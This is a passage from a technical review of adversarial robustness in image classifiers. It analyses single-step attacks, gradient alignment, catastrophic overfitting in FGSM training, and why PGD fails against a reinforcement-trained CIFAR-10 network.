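For the network with level-set training, rescaling the logits in the attack removed 39 points of apparent robustness. Attacks with rescaled cross-entropy left lower accuracy than attacks with ordinary cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 networks, and almost equal accuracy on the other. The logit margin and DLR sometimes produced weaker attacks than ordinary cross-entropy. Choosing the scale by Yu and colleagues' formula instead of setting the logit gap to 1 changed the results by at most 0.2 points.

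Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for level-set training, but not for the gains of 2 to 3 points on many adversarially trained networks. With a logit gap of 5, rounding changes the factor $1-p_y$ by only about one part in 100,000. But as the attack brings an image close to a decision boundary, the logit gap falls below 1, and rescaling then makes the output more peaked. This turns the gradient towards the highest-scoring wrong class, which seems a better explanation for the gains of 2 to 3 points.

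All these comparisons use many steps, so they don't directly measure the gain for a single-step attack. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) comes closer by changing the loss only for Auto-PGD's initial gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 70.28% with cross-entropy throughout and 68.23% with DLR throughout. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR gave 67.67%, while the reverse order gave 69.55%. The same pattern held on the other datasets tested. One possible reason is that DLR's first gradient can depend little on the correct class when the strongest rivals have similar logits. A loss that works well over 100 steps may therefore not be the best choice for a single step.

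An attack can start in the wrong direction even if the direction of its loss gradient doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. *Imbalanced Gradients* gives a one-dimensional example in which the correct logit falls quickly to the right of the input, while the wrong logit rises more slowly to the left. The gradient of the logit margin points right, where the label never changes within the budget, but moving left would change it. Changing the temperature can't correct this error, because it comes from how the logits change around the input. In 20-step attacks on four adversarially trained networks, raising the strongest wrong logit alone worked better than using the full logit margin. *Imbalanced Gradients* identifies label smoothing as a major cause of such misleading gradients.

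## When the loss near the input misleads a single step

In the linear classifiers above, only softmax could change the gradient's direction along a step. In a deep network, nonlinear logits can change it too, so a single-step attack may follow a direction that is useful only very close to the input.

### Measuring whether the direction lasts

One way to check is to compare the loss after a perturbation $\eta$ with the straight-line forecast from the input:

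$$\big|J(x+\eta) - J(x) - \eta\cdot\nabla_x J(x)\big| \approx \tfrac12\,\big|\eta^\top H\,\eta\big|$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If $H$ stays roughly constant, doubling the step quadruples the error.

A more useful check for an attack that searches over step lengths is the cosine between the gradient at the input and the gradient at a nearby point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, average this cosine over images and over random noise $\eta$ that changes each pixel by up to $\epsilon$. They call the result gradient alignment:

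$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\ \nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the region and about 0 if gradients at nearby points are perpendicular. It ignores changes in the gradient's length, so it is exactly 1 for the two-class linear classifier, even when the outputs are peaked and the straight-line forecast of the loss is badly wrong.

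A classifier with two classes and two inputs, $u$ and $v$, shows what happens when the logits bend. Suppose the correct class leads by

$$m(u,v) = 1 + 5\,|u-0.1| - 2v,$$

which a network can compute with two ReLU units. At the input $(0,0)$ the lead is 1.5 and its gradient is $(-5,-2)$, so FGSM increases both values. The lead falls to 0.8 at a step of 0.1. Beyond that, the first entry of the gradient is $+5$ and the lead grows again, so no step length changes the label. But the point $(0.1, 0.5)$ lies on the boundary, and the minimum $L_\infty$ size is 0.5. PGD with small steps finds a perturbation close to that size.

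The gradients on the two sides of the kink have a cosine similarity of $-0.72$, and the gradient alignment for a budget of 0.5 is 0.31. With only two classes, changing the temperature or switching to the logit margin would not change the step's direction, so the balance of the probabilities does not contribute to this failure.

### Networks trained on single-step attacks

Adversarial training takes much less compute with a single-step attack than with PGD. But Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that single-step training can reach a low loss in two different ways. The network can become robust to all perturbations within the budget, or its loss can curve near the images so that a single step no longer finds the harmful ones. The training loss alone can't be used to tell which has happened.

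Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet, using steps towards the least likely class, and an Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way. On 1,000 test images, the single-step attack reached 19% of a multi-step attack's loss against an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% against the adversarially trained one. (The paper says "within 19% of the optimum loss", but its conclusion only makes sense if the figure is a ratio.) The average cosine between single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

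A vanishing gradient can't explain this. The average gradient norm was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one. The attack also targeted the least likely class, so its gradient wouldn't vanish even if the network put nearly all its probability on one class.

The table gives error rates with a budget of 16/256. In the randomised attack, the attacker uses half the budget for a step with random signs, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half for a step along the gradient's signs.

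| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
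| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

Taking a random step away from the image before computing the gradient raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. The ordinary single-step attack therefore missed an adversarial perturbation within the budget for at least 38% of the images. The randomised attack computes one gradient, but it was more effective against this network than an attack that computes two.

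A random step can help an attack on the two-input classifier. If the attacker uses half of a budget of 0.75 for a step with random signs, the gradient step returns $u$ to 0 whichever way the random step moved it. The attack reaches the boundary in the half of cases where the random step increased $v$.

Training on the randomised attack doesn't solve the problem. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way kept more than 90% accuracy under the randomised attack but only 18% under 20-step PGD.

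Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, also trains the network on perturbations computed on other, fixed networks. The network in training can't weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss. For Inception v3, the single step then reached 13% or 18% of the multi-step loss, depending on the fixed networks used. The worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But multi-step attacks and the randomised attack still worked about as well as before when they used the network's own gradients.

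### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named a sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training on FGSM images, accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, even on the training data. Too large a step, or an unsuitable learning-rate schedule or number of epochs (passes through the training data), can make this more likely. They found that stopping early could partly rescue a run if the trainer regularly checked accuracy under PGD on a small batch.

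Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and the cosine between FGSM and PGD perturbations fell with it. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.

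After the collapse, FGSM at its full budget failed to find an existing perturbation for about 87% of the test images, though a shorter step in the same direction might have changed some of those labels. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a similar change, in which FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD early in training but much less later, when the loss is sharply curved near the images.

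Wong and colleagues reduced the problem by starting each FGSM step from a random point, and suggested that this worked by making the perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but setting every pixel change to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, the only values FGSM produces. The network kept 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the extra variety wasn't necessary.

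They propose that the random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. With a step of $\alpha$ from a random start, and the total change to each of $d$ pixel values limited to $\epsilon$, the expected $L_2$ length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}.$$

At the recommended $\alpha = 1.25\,\epsilon$, this length is $0.89\,\epsilon\sqrt d$, compared with $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for FGSM. The squared length, which governs the error of the linear approximation, is about a fifth smaller. As a test, they trained with plain FGSM but shortened its step from 8/255 to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 36.4% to 45.4%, close to the 45.6% they got with a random start.

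The random start raised the largest usable training budget from 6/255 to 9/255 but did not solve the problem. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%.

### Bending inside the network and the alignment penalty

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small pixel noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. The bending in this network therefore came mostly from that filter and not from softmax.

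The filter turns the gradient by switching ReLU units on and off. A unit contributes to the gradient only while it is on, and most of this filter's units were off on clean images. Random noise turned nearly half of them on. Suppose that 1% of the units are on at the image, 50% are on after the noise, and half of the original 1% stay on. If all units have equal weight, the cosine between the two gradients is

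$$\frac{0.005}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.07.$$

At the start of training, weights are random and gradients are well aligned. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that the alignment is at least 0.5 for a very wide one-layer network with random weights, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. This alignment helps explain why FGSM training works at first.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a multiple of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. This term penalises changes in the gradient's direction but not its length, so shrinking the gradient alone doesn't reduce the penalty. GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. This is good evidence that catastrophic overfitting requires the gradient's direction to change, at least in these networks. Training with GradAlign takes about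 three times as long as plain FGSM training, because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

Newer methods do slightly better than GradAlign. *SORA* (2026) lists several families of them, including ones that add random noise and ones that adjust the step size during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports that GradAlign reached 48.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The best single-step method before that paper reached 50.1%, and multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.5%.

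### What changes during the collapse

Pan gives the most detailed recent account of the cause. He repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with their exponential moving average (a running average that favours recent weights). Between two of these saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

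At a finer resolution, the cosine of the gradient direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. This order suggests that the change in gradient direction causes the collapse, or is at least an early part of it. Images with small logit gaps lost their robustness first, with a median gap of 1.02 for the images that failed early and 1.62 for the rest.

Pan then moved the model gradually from the averaged weights to the current weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but after the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along the same path. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so nothing in training pushes them back.

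This is a good explanation of why training doesn't recover, but it may understate how much the loss changes. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing with a factor of 0.4. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below 1.44 with ten classes, and a uniform output gives 2.30. A band of 7.5% either way would then cover a quarter to two fifths of the range between those two values.

His account also doesn't say what starts the drift in plain FGSM training. He describes this drift as biased, meaning that something keeps pushing the weights in one direction, and their average eventually follows. Resetting the weights to their average therefore gave only 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack in plain FGSM training. The same reset gave 50.5% with a training method that also penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images.

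Gradient direction doesn't always show that a network is failing either. In one of Pan's runs, the cosine on validation images stayed at 0.85 to the end, but the network had only 7.6% accuracy on test images under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation images.

Other accounts describe different parts of the change:

- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that a few training perturbations lower the loss instead of raising it even before the collapse, and that a penalty on them can prevent it.
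- *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network loses almost all the features that several classes share.
- *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network overfits to a trigger pattern in its training images.

The early perturbations that lower the loss fit Pan's finding that the direction begins to turn first. The networks could have lost shared features because of the collapse, since the evidence compares networks before and after it.

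None of this evidence settles whether outputs become more peaked or more balanced during the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's main results track accuracy, loss and gradient direction, and Pan reports logit gaps but not prediction entropy. The participation ratio in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measures how concentrated the input gradient is, not prediction entropy.

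Pan sketches how peaked outputs could contribute. Changes to the last layer can widen the logit gaps without changing any predictions, and the cross-entropy gradient then shrinks until short attacks stall. But rounding is an unlikely cause in his networks, because with a smoothing factor of 0.4 and ten classes, the training loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.8, and rounding only starts to matter at a gap of about 17. Wider gaps also wouldn't explain why the gradient changes direction.

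### A network trained by reinforcement learning

In catastrophic overfitting, the network trains on the same kind of attack that later fails against it. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, 2026) report unstable gradients in networks that trained only on clean images. They also measured prediction entropy, so their results are directly relevant to the role of balance.

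They compared ordinary supervised training with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. The action here is naming a class. Half the time the program draws the class uniformly at random, and otherwise from the network's predicted probabilities. The reward is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other, and the loss is the reward times the negative log probability of the drawn class.

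An image therefore contributes its usual cross-entropy gradient when the draw is correct and nothing when it is wrong. With ten classes, the average contribution is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$0.05 + 0.5\,p_y.$$

The multiplier is about 0.55 for an image the network classifies confidently and close to 0.05 for one it gets badly wrong. The method puts less weight on difficult images, though it doesn't directly reward balanced outputs. The reinforcement-trained networks also trained for 2,000 epochs and the supervised ones for 100, and only the supervised schedule lowered the learning rate at the end.

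The main comparison uses a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was 90.7% for the supervised network and 88.5% for the reinforcement-trained one.

| Attack | Budget | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | $L_2$, 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 7.0, no norm given | 15.4% | 16.7% |
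| Square Attack | 7.0, no norm given | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD transferred from the supervised network | $L_2$, 7.0 | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The large advantage in the first row nearly disappears in every other row. The transferred perturbations had the same norm and budget as those in the first row. In the transfer experiment, PGD on the reinforcement-trained network's own gradient left the network with 48.8% accuracy. PGD therefore failed to find an adversarial perturbation that existed for at least 40% of the images.

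Zou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say that this training makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

The budget of 7.0 for Auto-PGD and Square Attack is probably an $L_\infty$ budget of 7/255. The supervised network's accuracy of 15.4% lies between its accuracies under $L_\infty$ PGD at 4/255 (47.9%) and 8/255 (13.4%). An $L_2$ budget of 7.0 would be very large for a CIFAR-10 image, equivalent to changing every pixel value by 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. It should have left almost no accuracy, because $L_\infty$ PGD at 16/255 left only 0.3% with perturbations half that $L_2$ size.

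The Square Attack figures may not come from that attack alone. AutoAttack normally runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images still classified correctly after the earlier ones. In all of Zou and colleagues' AutoAttack results, accuracy falls or stays the same from one attack to the next, as it would in such a sequence. If the attacks were run this way, the results show that the full set left similar accuracy on both networks, but not how Square Attack would do by itself.

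### Perturbations that the $L_2$ attack missed

The appendices allow a more direct check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an $L_\infty$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ has an $L_2$ length of at most $55.4\,\epsilon$. In each row of the next table, the $L_2$ budget includes every perturbation that the $L_\infty$ budget allows. A fully effective $L_2$ attack would therefore reduce accuracy at least as much as the $L_\infty$ attack.

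| $L_\infty$ budget | Greatest $L_2$ length | Supervised, $L_\infty$ PGD | Reinforcement-trained, $L_\infty$ PGD | $L_2$ budget | Supervised, $L_2$ PGD | Reinforcement-trained, $L_2$ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 73.0% | 71.9% | 0.5 | 53.9% | 71.2% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 47.9% | 49.3% | 1.0 | 25.4% | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 2.0 | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 3.5 | 14.3% | 65.5% |

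At an $L_2$ budget of 3.5, PGD failed to find existing perturbations for at least 61% of the images with the reinforcement-trained network and at least 14% with the supervised one. The attack was weak against both networks, but much weaker against the reinforcement-trained one.

The $L_2$ attack also did badly against an ordinary supervised ResNet-18, which kept 46.1% accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 7.0. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoother functions that such architectures learn. But Jin and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 kept less than 0.1% accuracy under PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which allows an $L_2$ length of at most 0.87. The two networks were trained differently, but a gap this large suggests that the $L_2$ attack failed.

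Zou and colleagues attribute the failure to the size and direction of the gradients. During the attack, the gradient norm was about 0.1 in the reinforcement-trained network and 0.6 in the supervised one. The cosine between successive gradients was about $-0.2$ in the first network and 0.8 in the second. They argue that small gradients limit the progress of each step and that successive steps partly cancel.

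The argument about size is weak, because the $L_2$ attack divides the gradient by its length before taking a step. A small norm can also result from failure, because the factor $1-p_y$ keeps the gradient short while the network stays confident in the correct class.

The change in direction is a better explanation. A negative cosine means that each step partly reverses the one before, as when an attack keeps jumping across the kink in the two-input classifier. The $L_2$ attack still probably moved far enough, so the problem seems to be that it moved in poor directions. If the correlation between steps fades geometrically, 250 steps of length 0.3 with a cosine of $-0.2$ cover a net distance of about 3.9, more than twice the length of the perturbations with which $L_\infty$ PGD reduced accuracy to 15.8%.

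None of these experiments tests a single-step attack. Zou and colleagues use FGSM only to make training images for their adversarially trained networks. The most relevant measurement is of the gradient's direction, which varied much more under small random noise in the reinforcement-trained network. This suggests that one $L_2$ step would also do worse there. FGSM's effect is harder to predict, because the network's advantage almost disappeared when PGD used the gradient's sign, as FGSM does.

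Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more lasting gain on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under $L_\infty$ PGD at 8/255 was 38.5%, compared with 25.1% for supervised adversarial training, and the difference was similar under Auto-PGD. But on CIFAR-100, supervised adversarial training was slightly more accurate under Auto-PGD, at 19.0% compared with 18.0%. The much longer training could also explain some of the CIFAR-10 gain.

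### Does higher entropy explain the failed attack?

The reinforcement-trained network had higher mean prediction entropy under attack than the supervised one. Balanced outputs can misdirect a cross-entropy gradient, so the higher entropy could in principle have caused the attack to fail. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the $L_\infty$ version of PGD removed most of the apparent robustness even though it started from the same images and predicted probabilities as the $L_2$ version. In the three-class classifier, balance also harmed the sign step more than the $L_2$ step, the opposite of what happened here.

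Zou and colleagues treat the higher entropy as a consequence of the failed attack. An effective attack pushes an image well past the boundary, where the network confidently gives a wrong answer. An attack that makes little progress leaves more images near a boundary, where the probabilities are balanced. Their explanation is plausible for the images that the attack changed, but it can't account for any difference in entropy that existed before the attack.

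A common cause in the training could explain such a difference. Reinforcement training gives difficult images as little as a tenth of the weight of easy ones, so the network may remain uncertain about them. Its accuracy on the training images was 95.9%, compared with 98.3% for the supervised network, even though it trained for twenty times as many epochs. The same training could also have made the gradients unstable for a separate reason, such as the lack of a final reduction in the learning rate.

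Mean entropy can also hide very peaked outputs on many images. Under $L_2$ PGD, accuracy fell only from 71% to 66% as the budget rose from 0.5 to 3.5, possibly because the attack had almost no usable gradient on most images. If so, peaked outputs would have contributed to the failure even though the average output was more balanced.

The higher entropy most likely resulted partly from the failed attack and partly from a cause that also made the attack fail. Repeating the $L_2$ attack with rescaled logits would test whether balance had any direct effect. Supervised training for 2,000 epochs, with the same learning rate and each image weighted by $0.05 + 0.5\,p_y$, would help separate the effect of the random draws from the effects of longer training and different weights. Zou and colleagues report neither experiment.
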